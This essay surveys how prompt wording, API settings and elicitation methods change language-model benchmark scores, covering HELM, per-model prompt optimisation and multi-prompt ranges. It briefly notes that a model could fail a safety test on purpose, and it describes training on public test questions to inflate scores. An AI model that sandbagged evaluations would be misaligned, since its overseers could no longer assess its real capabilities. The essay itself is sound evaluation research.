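HELM's own results contain a larger gap. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely ending for a short passage, Meta's OPT-175B scored 79.1% when each ending appeared in a separate prompt without examples, and 30.2% when one prompt listed all the endings after five examples. The two set-ups differ in both layout and examples, so the result can't show which mattered more. Liang and colleagues also found that the best method varied from model to model, and called this "a fundamental challenge" for fair standardisation.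 They acknowledge that HELM gave five examples to T0++, which was designed to work with none.

These models are old, and most had learned only to continue text. Chat models brought a different problem. Anthropic's API rejected HELM's standard prompt for Claude 2 because the text lacked the required labels for the human and the assistant. Claude 3 accepted the prompt but answered in full sentences, so Mai and Liang added "Answer with only a single letter." They could not measure Claude's knowledge of the subjects while prompting it exactly like the other models.

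Their results suggest that the standard prompt may have disadvantaged other commercial models too. All eight API-only models in their table scored below their providers' figures, by 3.1 points on average. The 17 models with downloadable weights scored half a point above theirs on average. The providers of the eight may have used prompts that raised their scores, or the HELM template may have suited those models less well. Claude 3's full-sentence answers show that a template can suit a model poorly, but the scores alone aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

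A fixed public prompt prevents a company from tailoring the prompt to its model, but it also gives developers something to train for. Biderman and colleagues report that people fine-tuned models to match the Open LLM Leaderboard's format, down to the characters that separated parts of the prompt, without improving the underlying skill. Developers can also train on the test questions themselves. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) deliberately built "cheating" models this way, using the public test questions from all ten parts of HELM Lite, a smaller version of HELM.

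### Is a model that needs special wording less useful?

Some supporters of a fixed prompt welcome a lower score for a model that handles it badly, and consider that score accurate. A model that needs carefully chosen words takes more of its users' time and makes them more likely to get a bad answer without knowing why. Liang and colleagues treat prompts as user behaviour, which an evaluator should not optimise, and hope that models will become interoperable, so that similar prompts work well on all of them.

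The argument is sound if the score is meant to measure how well a model does with the prompts people typically write. But then the fixed prompt has to resemble those prompts, and HELM's doesn't, because few people put five solved exam questions before their own and ask for a single letter. Biderman and colleagues similarly complain that the prompts in popular knowledge benchmarks look more like exams for humans than like real requests. GPT-NeoX's failure with letters would matter to someone building a multiple-choice quiz but hardly at all to someone asking why ice floats. Even a realistic prompt is only one of many that people might write, so an evaluator would need a sample of them to estimate typical performance.

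The argument fails if the score is meant to show a model's best performance. A safety evaluator who saw only GPT-NeoX's 26.5% would conclude that the model could not answer school science questions, even though it scored 72.4% with another format. The penalty also misleads a company that plans to tune its prompt, because tuning will remove the difficulty before customers encounter it. Researchers have since rerun HELM with optimised prompts to measure how much the fixed prompts understate what models can do.

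When a fixed prompt doesn't suit a model, the resulting loss in score should count in a ranking of how easy models are to use without preparation, but it is an error if a researcher wants to know which training data improved a model's knowledge of science more.

### Requests that current models no longer accept

Liang and colleagues defined a language model as a black box that takes a prompt and settings such as temperature, and returns text and log-probabilities. GPT-6.2 does not fit this definition, because OpenAI tells developers to leave out temperature, the related sampling setting top_p, and the options that return log-probabilities. Other providers have withdrawn or restricted different parts of the request that earlier models accepted.

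Evaluators used temperature 0 to make the model choose its most likely token every time, so that a second run would give nearly the same answers. On GPT-6.2 they have to average out random variation over several runs, which costs more. Claude Fable 5.1 returns an error for any temperature other than the default, according to LiteLLM, a tool for sending requests to many providers' models. OpenRouter, a similar service, ignores the setting for Claude Opus 4.7. Silently ignoring the setting is worse for an evaluator than returning an error, because the harness may record a temperature of 0 that the model never used.

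Google advises against lowering Gemini 3's temperature but still allows it. If low values harm the model's reasoning, an evaluator who applies the old standard of 0 to every model that allows it will put Gemini 3 at a disadvantage. Google gives no figures for the size of the effect.

Likelihood scoring is impossible without log-probabilities, so evaluators can't run MMLU's original code on GPT-6.2, or the version of HellaSwag on which OPT scored 79.1%. They also can't measure calibration in the usual way, by checking whether the answers that a model considers 80% likely are right about 80% of the time. A model can state its confidence in words, but those words may not match the probabilities. As early as 2022, HELM couldn't obtain the necessary probabilities from five of its 30 models. Mai and Liang switched to generated answer letters in 2024, partly because the API for Claude 3 didn't supply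 log-probabilities.

Evaluators also used to compare a model's immediate answers with its answers after reasoning. Some leading models no longer allow immediate answers. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* states that developers cannot turn off the model's thinking, and OpenAI tells anyone who used the "none" or "minimal" effort level to choose "low" for GPT-6.2. This also makes HELM's limit of one output token a problem. On Claude models, the limit covers both thinking and reply, so a model that thinks first would use up its only token before giving the answer letter.

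A prefilled answer is the opening of a reply, such as "Answer: (", that the evaluator writes and the model continues. The next token is then almost certain to be a letter, so the harness can read it without searching through an explanation. In a chat API, prefilling was the closest equivalent to HELM's template, which ends with "Answer:". Claude models from version 4.6 onwards reject requests that end with a prefilled answer. Anthropic suggests using plain instructions instead, or structured outputs, a feature that restricts the reply to a given format.

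Another substitute was to make the model answer through a tool that accepts only the permitted letters. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* says that these models also reject requests that force them to use a tool. The evaluator now has to either rely on the model to follow an instruction, which most current models do, or use the formatting feature and check that other providers' versions impose the same limits.

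Chain-of-thought templates often ask the model to write its reasoning in a marked section before the answer, and several current Claude models may refuse to do this. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a "reasoning" field in a structured reply can also trigger a refusal. The refusal arrives as a normal response, not an error, so a harness may not detect it. Anthropic's default fallback does not pass a question refused for this reason to another model, so the evaluator has to reword the template.

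The loss of accuracy may be small, since these models think before answering anyway. The larger loss is to evaluators who read the reasoning to find out whether a wrong answer came from missing knowledge, an arithmetic error or a misread question. They can ask for a summary of the model's thinking, but the summary may omit the step that went wrong.

Requests that still work can also be handled differently. If a request doesn't specify an effort level, Claude Opus 5 runs it at high effort and Opus 5.5 runs it at medium. From GPT-6.2 onwards, the API's top-level instructions come after the user's input, so an unchanged request produces a prompt in a different order. Until 22 June 2026, OpenRouter ignored its general reasoning-effort setting for Claude 4.6 and newer models, so an evaluator who sent the same request before and after that date could have measured the same model at two effort levels.

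An evaluator can still fix the questions, the wording of the format request, the rule for extracting answers and the number of runs. But the API settings, especially the reasoning effort, have to vary with the model, and somebody has to choose them. Liang and colleagues recommended in 2022 that developers declare how others should evaluate their models. Evaluators now depend on that information for these settings, because providers decide which values their models accept.

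## The case for prompting each model for its best result

If some settings have to differ between models anyway, an evaluator can also choose the whole prompt separately for each model to get its best performance. The argument for this starts from the fact that success is stronger evidence about ability than failure. Lucky guesses aside, a model that solves a problem under one prompt has shown the ability to solve it, whereas a model that fails may lack the ability or may have misread the instructions, refused to answer, or given the right answer in a form that the harness didn't recognise.

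Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that an evaluation can set a lower bound on a model's capability but not an upper bound, because evaluators have no principled way to tell whether a better attempt would have succeeded where one failed. In one of their examples, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw, in a security benchmark. Another project then gave the same model a new scaffold (the software that supplies an agent with tools and organises its work), and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when allowed several. The new scaffold changed much more than the wording of the prompt, so the example illustrates how badly an evaluation can underestimate a model, but not how much a better prompt alone would improve the result.

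Underestimates are most dangerous in safety testing. A company that releases a model because it failed a test of hacking skill is relying on attackers to be no better than the evaluators at drawing out that skill. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluators have to be better than attackers at finding dangerous capabilities. Evaluators may have an advantage, such as access to a version of the model without safety training, but they lose most of it if the model's weights are public. A model could also fail a test on purpose, and a better prompt may not reveal that.

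### Official guidance on elicitation

The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* summarises a checklist that the institute's researchers follow when they test models for the British government. They establish a baseline, run a pilot study, decide what kind of analysis they will do, and report techniques that failed as well as those that worked. They fix glaring failures and try every prompting technique that could improve performance, including chain-of-thought prompting. The institute cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would, though it counts tools and repeated attempts as elicitation, as well as prompts. It describes elicitation as partly a craft and warns that current methods often transfer poorly from one model or task to another.

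Two of its researchers, Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen, explain in *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI* how they apply this to sets of questions. They optimise the prompt for each model separately because they found that some models respond particularly well to few-shot examples and others are sensitive to temperature. They take the examples from a training set, compare techniques on a validation set, and use the best combination on a test set. In validation and testing, they average over about five answers per question. Keeping the sets separate matters because an evaluator could get any model to score 100% by putting the answers in the prompt.

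Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen would ideally repeat the search for each type of user, allowing only the techniques that user would realistically have. In practice they search once, using every technique likely to help, and call this a compromise. The resulting score estimates what a highly skilled user could get from the model, which may be far more than a novice could.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK, the US and the EU, has also published guidance on this, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). For a fair comparison, it says, evaluators should always score replies in the same way, but whether they should also standardise prompts and settings depends on their purpose. If they want to know what a model is capable of, a prompt that suits it badly "tells you little". The guidance allows evaluators to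 revise prompts by hand or with an optimiser, as long as they record each change, the reason for it and its effect.

As a starting point, the network suggests using two to five questions for informal exploration, 70–80% for tuning the prompt and 20–30% for the final score. On GPQA Diamond, that would leave 40 to 59 questions for the score. With 50 questions, a model that scores 85% would have a 95% confidence interval of about 75% to 95%, so a gain of a few points from better prompting could go undetected. The network says the percentages are only a rule of thumb and the absolute number of tuning questions matters more. An evaluator could tune on the roughly 250 questions in the GPQA main set that are not in Diamond, and keep all 198 Diamond questions for the score.

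The network built on NIST AI 800-2, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the institute released the draft in January 2026, took comments until the end of March and intends the practices to be voluntary. The draft's term for elicitation is "performance optimisation". Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, lists comparability, resemblance to real use and cost control among the draft's principles. These can conflict, because a long search for each model's best prompt costs more than using a single prompt and may produce one that no customer would write.

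According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation, such as prompt engineering, in their safety evaluations. The elicitation must match both the abilities of people who might misuse the model and the way each company expects its customers to use it.

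### Guide, expert or optimiser

To find a good prompt for each model, an evaluator can follow the provider's guide, have experts revise the prompt by hand, or run a prompt optimiser.

The provider's guide takes the least effort to use and draws on experience that no outsider has. But *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization* (Richter, Ghamizi and Papadakis, 2026) criticises existing guidelines, including providers' own, as unsystematic and too general to help with a particular task. For example, a coding guideline may tell users to state all the conditions a function must satisfy without helping them notice that the order of a list matters. The paper's system generates guidelines for one type of task and improved results by 15.5% to 81.7% on average.

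These figures mostly don't apply to benchmarks. Richter and colleagues started with requests that lacked important details, and their guidelines helped a simulated user add those details. The simulated user was a language model that could see the reference answer, with filters meant to keep it from copying the solution. By contrast, the GPQA question about the two quantum states already includes everything needed to solve it. Richter and colleagues' guidelines also did better than generic ones on programming tasks with no missing details, which is closer to an evaluator's situation.

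Expert revision takes more time, but an expert can read the replies and find out what went wrong. METR (2024), a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, published example guidelines for this. Evaluators first work on a development set, where they sort failures into three kinds:

- Spurious failures have an easy fix that works on nearly any task. The model may refuse, get a simple format wrong or wait for approval that nobody will give.
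- Real failures have no obvious fix, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept.
- Tradeoffs have a fix that helps on some tasks and hurts on others. A model that checks every step may run out of tokens, but telling it to check less could cause errors elsewhere.

On the test set, the evaluators still correct every spurious failure, or count the run as a success, but they leave real failures uncorrected. METR applies the same principle to hints. A failure caused by a missing fact is spurious if one piece of text could supply the fact for all tasks, as with the current date. Evaluators may not give a hint that helps with only one task, because the model should have worked out what the hint says. For the question about the quantum states, an evaluator could tell the model how to format its answer but not remind it of the uncertainty principle.

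At the end, the evaluators state that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. Ideally, another team then tries to prove them wrong. This gives readers some reason to trust a low score, but it doesn't establish an upper bound on the model's capability. METR had not yet done a full evaluation this way and described its recommendations as informed guesses.

A prompt optimiser replaces the expert with an algorithm that needs practice questions with known answers. MIPROv2 is one of the optimisers in DSPy, an open-source framework for building programs around language models. It first runs the model on practice questions and keeps the replies that reach the right answer as candidate few-shot examples. A language model then writes candidate instructions, using a summary of the practice data, a description of the program, those examples and the results of earlier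 attempts.

The algorithm now has to find the best combination of an instruction and a set of examples. Testing every combination would be expensive, so MIPROv2 scores a few on separate validation questions and fits a statistical model that predicts the score from the choices made. It uses these predictions to pick the next combination to test, a method known as Bayesian search. After a set number of trials it returns the combination v with the highest average score on the n validation questions:

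v* = argmaxᵥ (1/n) Σ μ(reply to question i under prompt v, correct answer i)

For multiple-choice questions, the score μ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. MIPROv2, an automatic prompt optimizer, can repeat the same search for every model, which is hard to guarantee with human experts. But it can only choose among the prompts it has generated, and it would not report that the evaluation harness had cut off half the question.

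### HELM with optimised prompts

In *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025) used DSPy to measure how much prompting changes models' scores on HELM. They tested six models with five prompting methods on seven benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, GPQA, GSM8K's school mathematics problems, and four medical tests. The first method was HELM's usual prompt, without examples or a request to reason. The second put the same instruction into DSPy's layout, and the third added a request to reason step by step. The fourth, BFRS, also searched for good few-shot examples by trying 16 random sets. The fifth was MIPROv2, with 13 trials. They scored all the replies with HELM.

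| Model | HELM prompt | DSPy layout | Chain-of-thought | BFRS | MIPROv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 Mini | 70.9% | 73.2% | 72.7% | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64.8% | 65.1% | 69.4% | 69.3% | 69.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61.4% | 61.7% | 66.2% | 66.2% | 66.2% |
| GPT-4o | 61.0% | 59.7% | 65.7% | 65.9% | 65.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.2% | 59.2% | 64.0% | 64.2% | 62.1% |
| Qwen3 4B | 47.8% | 49.3% | 59.0% | 60.3% | 60.4% |
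| Average | 60.5% | 61.4% | 66.2% | 66.5% | 66.2% |

Scores rose by 6 percentage points on average when each model had its best prompt instead of HELM's, and the ranking changed on five of the seven benchmarks. On MMLU-Pro, o3 Mini led Claude 3.7 Sonnet 77.1% to 76.3% with HELM's prompt, but Claude led 80.6% to 78.4% when each had its best prompt. On MedCalc-Bench, which requires calculations from patients' notes, o3 Mini went from 13 points ahead of Claude to 0.6 behind. On GSM8K, GPT-4o went from 3 points behind Gemini 2.0 Flash to 6.5 ahead.

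Nearly all of the average gain came from asking the models to reason. This raised the average from 61.4% to 66.2%, and the two optimisers together averaged 66.3%. In a further test on MedCalc-Bench, Aali and colleagues kept the instructions and examples the same and changed only whether GPT-4o reasoned before answering. It averaged 19.9% without reasoning and 26.8% with it. The optimisers also added about 1,800 tokens to each request, while chain-of-thought prompting added 164. They did better in one other test, which measured how exactly models follow instructions. Qwen3 4B scored 78.8% on it with MIPROv2 and 75.3% with chain-of-thought prompting.

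All three reversals described above also appear when every model gets the same chain-of-thought prompt, which weakens the study as an argument for giving each model its own prompt. With that shared prompt, Claude leads o3 Mini by 79.7% to 76.2% on MMLU-Pro and by 35.3% to 34.2% on MedCalc-Bench, and GPT-4o leads Gemini by 90.7% to 83.1% on GSM8K. A supporter of fixed prompts could accept all these results and just choose a better fixed prompt. The reversals between Claude and o3 Mini are also easy to explain, because o3 Mini reasons without being asked and Claude, as tested here, did not reason under HELM's prompt.

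The results on GPQA are better evidence that models need different prompts. Moving HELM's instruction into DSPy's layout, without asking the models to reason, raised Llama's score by 15 points and o3 Mini's by 9, but lowered GPT-4o's by 4.

Choosing the best of several methods after seeing the test scores also biases the result upwards, because the highest score is partly due to luck. If the scores of five equally good prompts have independent errors with a standard deviation of σ, the highest will exceed the true value by 1.16σ on average. On GPQA, the margins that Aali and colleagues report imply a σ of about 2.4 points, so the bias could reach 2.8 points. It is probably smaller, because all the prompts are tested on the same questions and so share much of the error. The bias can't account for most of the average gain, because an evaluator who had chosen chain-of-thought prompting in advance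 would have measured 5.7 of the 6.1 points.

The individual changes in rank are less certain. On MMLU-Pro, the 95% margins are 2.4 points for Claude's best score and 3.1 for o3 Mini's, both larger than the 2.2-point gap between them. On the same benchmark, Qwen3 4B overtook Llama 3.3 70B, a model about 18 times its size, by 0.1 points. Its gain relative to Llama is real, since it had trailed by 20 points, but the remaining gap is too small to show which is now ahead. GPT-4o's new lead on GSM8K is well outside the margins. Aali and colleagues also ran a paired test over all models and benchmarks together, and each method that asked for reasoning beat HELM's prompt significantly, which supports the average gain but not any particular change in rank.

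The paper's figures also cast doubt on how well it separated training and validation questions from test questions. Aali and colleagues state that the optimisers never saw HELM's test set. On MedBullets, however, the training and validation questions add up to 308, the same as the number of test questions. On GPQA, there are 448 training and validation questions and 446 test questions, but even the largest version of GPQA has only 546 questions in total. Unless the paper misstates these numbers, most of the GPQA test questions were also used for training or validation. The chain-of-thought prompt used no training or validation questions, so this overlap can't explain its gain.

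All six models date from 2024 or 2025, and five of them reasoned before answering only if the prompt asked them to. Most current models reason by default, so they should gain much less from being asked. o3 Mini, the closest comparison in the study, scored half a point lower with chain-of-thought than with DSPy's layout alone. Aali and colleagues also limited replies to fewer than 200 tokens, which leaves little room to work through a difficult physics problem. Even the best scores in the table may be well below what these models could do.

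### Unequal effort, overfitting and self-serving choices

When each model gets its own prompt, evaluators can work harder on one model than on another. At the UK institute, Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen deliberately spend more time on models from unfamiliar families and on those that seem likely to surpass the previous best. If their scores were used to rank models, part of a model's lead could come from the extra work. This matters less for a safety decision, because the evaluator wants to know whether a model has crossed a threshold, and extra work on the model most likely to have crossed it makes the answer more reliable.

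An evaluator ranking models can give each one the same optimiser, practice questions and number of trials. This is affordable, since the most expensive optimisation in the HELM study cost less than $10. But the same search can raise one model's score and lower another's. On MMLU-Pro, MIPROv2 had only 70 practice questions in total, although its designers intended it for at least 200. It found Claude's best prompt, but Llama scored only 56.5% with the prompt it chose, compared with 64.7% with HELM's prompt and 68.5% with chain-of-thought. An evaluator can limit such losses by keeping the ordinary prompts among the candidates.

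The choice of optimiser can favour a model too. When Aali and colleagues tried a different optimiser, GEPA, on MMLU-Pro, GPT-4o scored 73.2%, its highest with any method. Gemini scored 69.5%, almost 6 points less than with chain-of-thought. GPT-4o scored higher than Gemini with GEPA but lower with every other method.

A prompt is overfitted when it works well on the practice questions used to develop it but not on new ones. Evaluators guard against this by keeping the test questions separate, and METR also suggests comparing the scores on the two sets. If the practice score is much higher, the prompt may be overfitted, and evaluators should test a less specialised version.

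Even with separate data, they may not be able to tell which prompt is best. Du, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, wrote 20 prompts each for GSM8K and MMLU and tested them with three small open models on five random samples of questions, to see whether the same prompt came first each time. With 200 questions per sample, the prompt that won most often came first in one to three of the five samples. For Mistral 7B on MMLU, a different prompt won each sample.

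The overall ranking of the prompts was steadier. With 200 questions, the average rank correlation between samples ranged from 0.60 to 0.91, depending on the model and benchmark. Du and colleagues explain that weak prompts reliably rank near the bottom, while the strong ones are so close that small changes in the sample reorder them. This makes the instability less worrying for elicitation. If several prompts are almost equally good, choosing the second best lowers the score only slightly, and the evaluator can still estimate the model's best performance by testing the chosen prompt on new questions. But a few hundred questions are not enough to support a claim that one particular wording is the best for a model.

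Du and colleagues propose choosing the prompt with the highest lower confidence bound instead of the highest mean:

LCB = mean score − z × σ/√K

Here σ is the standard deviation of a prompt's score across K samples, and z sets the penalty for inconsistency. In one case the rule raised accuracy on a held-out sample from 22.8% to 31.2%. But across all 18 combinations of model, benchmark and sample size, it did better than the mean in six, worse in four and the same in eight. Larger practice sets are probably a more dependable remedy.

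When providers test their own models, the most serious objection is that they can choose prompts that favor those models. Google used an elaborate prompt for Gemini Ultra when it compared the model with GPT-4 on MMLU in 2023. That was consistent with aiming for the best result, but the comparison failed because GPT-4's score did not come from a similar search for the best prompt.

The rules of MTEB, a current leaderboard, have the same weakness. MTEB ranks embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that software can compare texts by meaning. Many of these models take a short instruction along with the text, and contributors to MTEB may choose their own. In *One prompt is not enough*, Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026) tested six small models on 11 datasets with about 40 plausible instructions for each. For most of the models, the reported score was higher than the median score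 across these instructions.

Developers know which instructions they trained a model on, and an evaluator looking for the best result would want them to use that knowledge, so a score above the median isn't evidence of cheating. Some reported scores were also far too low. On several datasets, the BGE family's default prompts did worse than most of the alternatives. The problem is that the leaderboard may compare a score from a careful prompt search with one from a default prompt that nobody checked.

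Kostiuk and Enevoldsen simulated the effect on the ranking. When bge-large was given its best instruction for each dataset and the other models kept their defaults, it rose from fifth place to third. When the others were given their worst instructions instead, any of the six could come first, including bge-small, which is normally last. No contributor to MTEB can choose its competitors' prompts, so the second result applies only where one party controls the whole comparison, as a company does in its own launch announcement. Embedding models don't write answers, so the size of these effects may not carry over to chat models, but chat model developers have the same incentive to choose prompts that favor their own models.

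An independent evaluator can remove most of this incentive by running the same published search for every model and reporting how many prompts it tried. Providers could still suggest prompts, which the evaluator would compare with the others on the practice questions. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen instead recommend testing every model with several prompts and publishing the spread of scores alongside the single figure.

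## The case for reporting a range over many prompts

An evaluator who publishes the spread of scores over several prompts, as Kostiuk and Enevoldsen recommend, doesn't have to defend any one prompt as the right one. The argument is that prompts are a sample from a larger pool, as Miller says of questions. A score from one prompt is therefore a single draw from the distribution of scores that reasonable prompts would produce, and it can't show where the centre of that distribution lies or how wide it is.

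Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025), in *ReliableEval*, put this formally. Let S be the set of all prompts that preserve a benchmark's meaning, and let ε(s) be a model's score with prompt s. Evaluators usually report ε(s) for one arbitrary prompt and then make claims about the model in general. Lior and colleagues would have them estimate the mean and variance over the whole set instead:

μ = (1/|S|) Σ ε(s)  and  σ² = (1/|S|) Σ (ε(s) − μ)²

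Both formulas give every prompt equal weight, which assumes that all prompts with the same meaning are equally likely.

Evaluators should report a range partly because they can't reliably recognise a good prompt by reading it. Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova (2023), in *The language of prompting*, tested 550 handwritten prompts that varied in grammar and choice of synonyms. When they asked Meta's OPT-30B whether film reviews were positive, its average accuracy was 82% for questions with "may" and 66% for the same questions with "might". Accuracy didn't depend in any consistent way on a prompt's length or on how common or ambiguous its words were. Prompts that worked well for one model or dataset often worked badly for another.

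### How FormatSpread finds the extremes

In June 2023, the researcher Armen Aghajanyan posted that writing "(A)" instead of "A" before the options had raised an internal model's MMLU score by 6 to 10 points. He concluded that evaluation requires "marginalizing across all prompts that describe the task, not point estimate of one", which means averaging over those prompts. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) cite this post in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, which measures the effect of formatting on 53 tasks. They varied only punctuation, spacing, capital letters and the numbering of options, keeping the wording and the worked examples the same.

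In one task, the model had to label the type of stereotype in a short passage. Removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4% to 83%. Guessing among the four labels would give 25%, so the format with colons presumably pushed the model towards particular wrong labels. The paper's headline figure, a 76-point difference between equivalent formats on LLaMA-2-13B (a Meta model from 2023), is an extreme case. Across models and tasks, the median difference between the best and worst of 10 random formats was 7.5 points.

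Testing hundreds of formats on every question is expensive, so Sclar and colleagues designed FormatSpread, an algorithm that looks for the best and worst formats within a fixed budget. It works as follows:

1. A set of rules generates formats equivalent to the original. "Passage: [text]" can become "PASSAGE - [text]", for example, but the word itself stays.
2. The algorithm takes a random sample of these formats, such as 320, and gives each one a probability distribution for its true accuracy.
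3. It draws one value from each distribution, picks the format with the highest value and tests that format on a small batch of new questions.
4. It updates the format's distribution with the results and returns to step 3, until it has spent half the budget.
5. It spends the other half looking for the worst format, picking the lowest value each time and reusing the earlier results.
6. It reports the highest and lowest accuracy. The difference between them is the spread.

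Statisticians call steps 3 and 4 Thompson sampling. Formats that have done well get more tests, but a format with few results keeps a wide distribution, so the algorithm still tries it occasionally. For a task with 2,500 questions and 320 formats, FormatSpread came within 2 points of the true spread using 5% of the 800,000 possible tests. On OpenAI's GPT-3.5, it found a median spread of 6.4 points at an average cost of less than $10 per task.

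Formatting also affected comparisons between models. When one of LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points with one format, the other led by at least 2 points with another format 14% of the time.

The spread has two weaknesses. It grows with the number of formats tested, because a larger sample is more likely to include an unusually good or bad one. Sclar and colleagues estimate that going from 10 formats to 20 would widen the spread by 5 points or more on about 17% of tasks, so spreads from different studies are comparable only if they tested similar numbers of prompts. The spread also shows only the best and worst scores. A range from 20% to 90% could mean that one format in 320 scores poorly or that half of them do.

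### What each summary measure is for

Mizrahi and colleagues made the broader case for multi-prompt evaluation a few months later, using paraphrases of the instructions. On 15 of 25 tasks, they found two paraphrases that put the models in mostly opposite orders. On one task, T0++ came first out of 11 models with one paraphrase and ninth with another. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered the average accuracy of Flan-T5-large by 28 points and raised that of Flan-T5-XL, a larger version of the same model, by 46.

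The choice of summary measure can decide which model looks better. Suppose an evaluator tests two models with the same five prompts. Model A scores 70, 72, 71, 69 and 73, and model B scores 60, 78, 74, 62 and 76.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over prompts | 71 | 70 | A buyer whose staff will write many different prompts |
| Best prompt | 73 | 78 | A company that will tune one fixed prompt, or a safety evaluator looking for dangerous skills |
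| Worst prompt | 69 | 60 | A company whose product must work even for customers who write poor prompts |
| Spread (best minus worst) | 4 | 18 | A reader deciding how far to trust a score from a single prompt |

A leads on the mean and on the worst prompt, while B leads on the best prompt and on three of the five prompts. An evaluator who picked one prompt at random would therefore have a 60% chance of reporting that B is better. B also has the higher median, 74 to 71, so which model typically performs better depends on whether the evaluator uses the mean or the median. Reporting the spread alone is not enough, because a model that scores 30 with every prompt has a spread of zero.

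Mizrahi and colleagues also propose a combined score for choosing a model that will serve many applications. It multiplies the best score by a factor that shrinks as the gap between best and mean grows:

combined = best × (1 − (best − mean))

This gives 0.73 × 0.98 = 0.715 for A and 0.78 × 0.92 = 0.718 for B. The measure rewards robustness, but B still comes out narrowly ahead because the formula has no term for the worst score. A company that can't accept a score of 60% should look at the worst score directly.

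Either provider in the example could also easily select a favourable result. B's provider could publish only the scores from the second prompt, where B leads by 6 points, and A's provider could publish only those from the first, where A leads by 10. Lior and colleagues found that real models' ranges often overlapped, which makes the same selection possible. They recommend publishing box plots, which show the median and the middle half of the scores.

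### How PromptEval fills in the missing results

An evaluator would ordinarily have to run the whole benchmark 100 times to draw such a plot for 100 prompts. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced PromptEval, which estimates the distribution from a small share of the possible prompt-question pairs.

Suppose an evaluator has 100 prompts and 200 questions, which makes 20,000 pairs, but can run only 400 of them. PromptEval first chooses the pairs so that every prompt gets the same number of questions (four) and every question appears with the same number of prompts (two). It then runs the model on those pairs and records each answer as right or wrong.

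Averaging the four results for each prompt would be misleading. Each prompt could score only 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, so the distribution would look far too wide, and a prompt that happened to get four hard questions would look bad. PromptEval instead fits a model that separates the effect of the prompt from the difficulty of the question. In its simplest form, the probability of a correct answer to question j with prompt i is

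P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − βⱼ)))

where θᵢ is higher for prompts that suit the model better and βⱼ is higher for harder questions. This is the Rasch model from educational testing, with prompts in the place of students. PromptEval finds the values of θ and β that make the 400 observed results most likely. If a prompt has θ = 1 and a question has β = −0.5, for example, the estimated chance of a correct answer is 82%.

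The algorithm fills in the other 19,600 pairs with these estimated probabilities. Each prompt's score is the average of its 200 values, four observed and 196 estimated. PromptEval then sorts the 100 scores to find the quantiles. The fifth-lowest score is the 5% quantile, and the 95th-lowest is the 95% quantile.

Four results provide little information about any one prompt, so better versions of the method also use the prompt's text. They estimate θ from features such as colons and line breaks, or from an embedding of the prompt. Results from one prompt then help estimate θ for similar prompts.

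Maia Polo and colleagues checked the estimates against complete results from three benchmarks. They could often estimate the median accurately from 200 pairs, less than 1% of the pairs in a typical MMLU subject, but extreme quantiles required more. Overall, PromptEval estimated distributions accurately with as much computation as two to four ordinary runs.

"Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs" interprets the median score across 100 prompts as typical performance, the 95% quantile as what an expert prompt writer could achieve, and the 5% quantile as what a user unfamiliar with prompting might get. The 95% quantile may understate what an expert could achieve, because an expert can read the model's mistakes and write a prompt that isn't among the 100. The 5% quantile is realistic only if inexperienced users write prompts like the worst ones in the set.

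The basic formula also assumes that a better prompt is better for every question. A prompt that helps with calculations but hurts on questions about law breaks this assumption. The proof that the estimates converge to the right answer requires the formula to be correct, though the tests on real benchmarks suggest the method tolerates some error of this kind.

Maia Polo and colleagues also ran 15 open models on MMLU with 100 templates each. Within single subjects, the average spread was around 10 points for most models. Some of that is chance, because a typical subject has only about 250 questions and the spread is the gap between the highest and lowest of 100 scores. But when scores were averaged over all 57 subjects, the spreads were fairly small, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct ranked first with every template. A range is therefore more informative for a short test of one skill than for a broad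 average, where prompt effects partly cancel out.

### Which prompts belong in the range

A mean or quantile describes a particular set of prompts, and researchers haven't agreed on what that set should be. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models to rate language learners' responses, draws on generalizability theory. Researchers use this theory to estimate how far a score obtained under one set of conditions carries over to others they consider equally acceptable, so the estimate depends on which conditions they accept.

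Evaluators often use machine paraphrases because they take little work to produce. About one in eight of those that Mizrahi and colleagues generated were unsuitable, but removing them hardly changed the models' rankings, so evaluators may not need to check every paraphrase by hand. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen found that machine-written and human-written instructions produced broadly similar distributions of scores. However, their instructions were for embedding models and averaged fewer than eight words, and longer prompts leave more room for machine and human wording to differ.

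Real users also make typing errors. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, found that errors such as typos and split words lowered scores more than machine paraphrases did. Claude Opus 4.5 lost up to 6.5 points from such errors, compared with 0.4 from paraphrases. The researchers suggest that a language model may make a question easier by standardising the language when rewriting it. If so, an evaluator who samples only machine paraphrases could overestimate how well a model copes with what people type.

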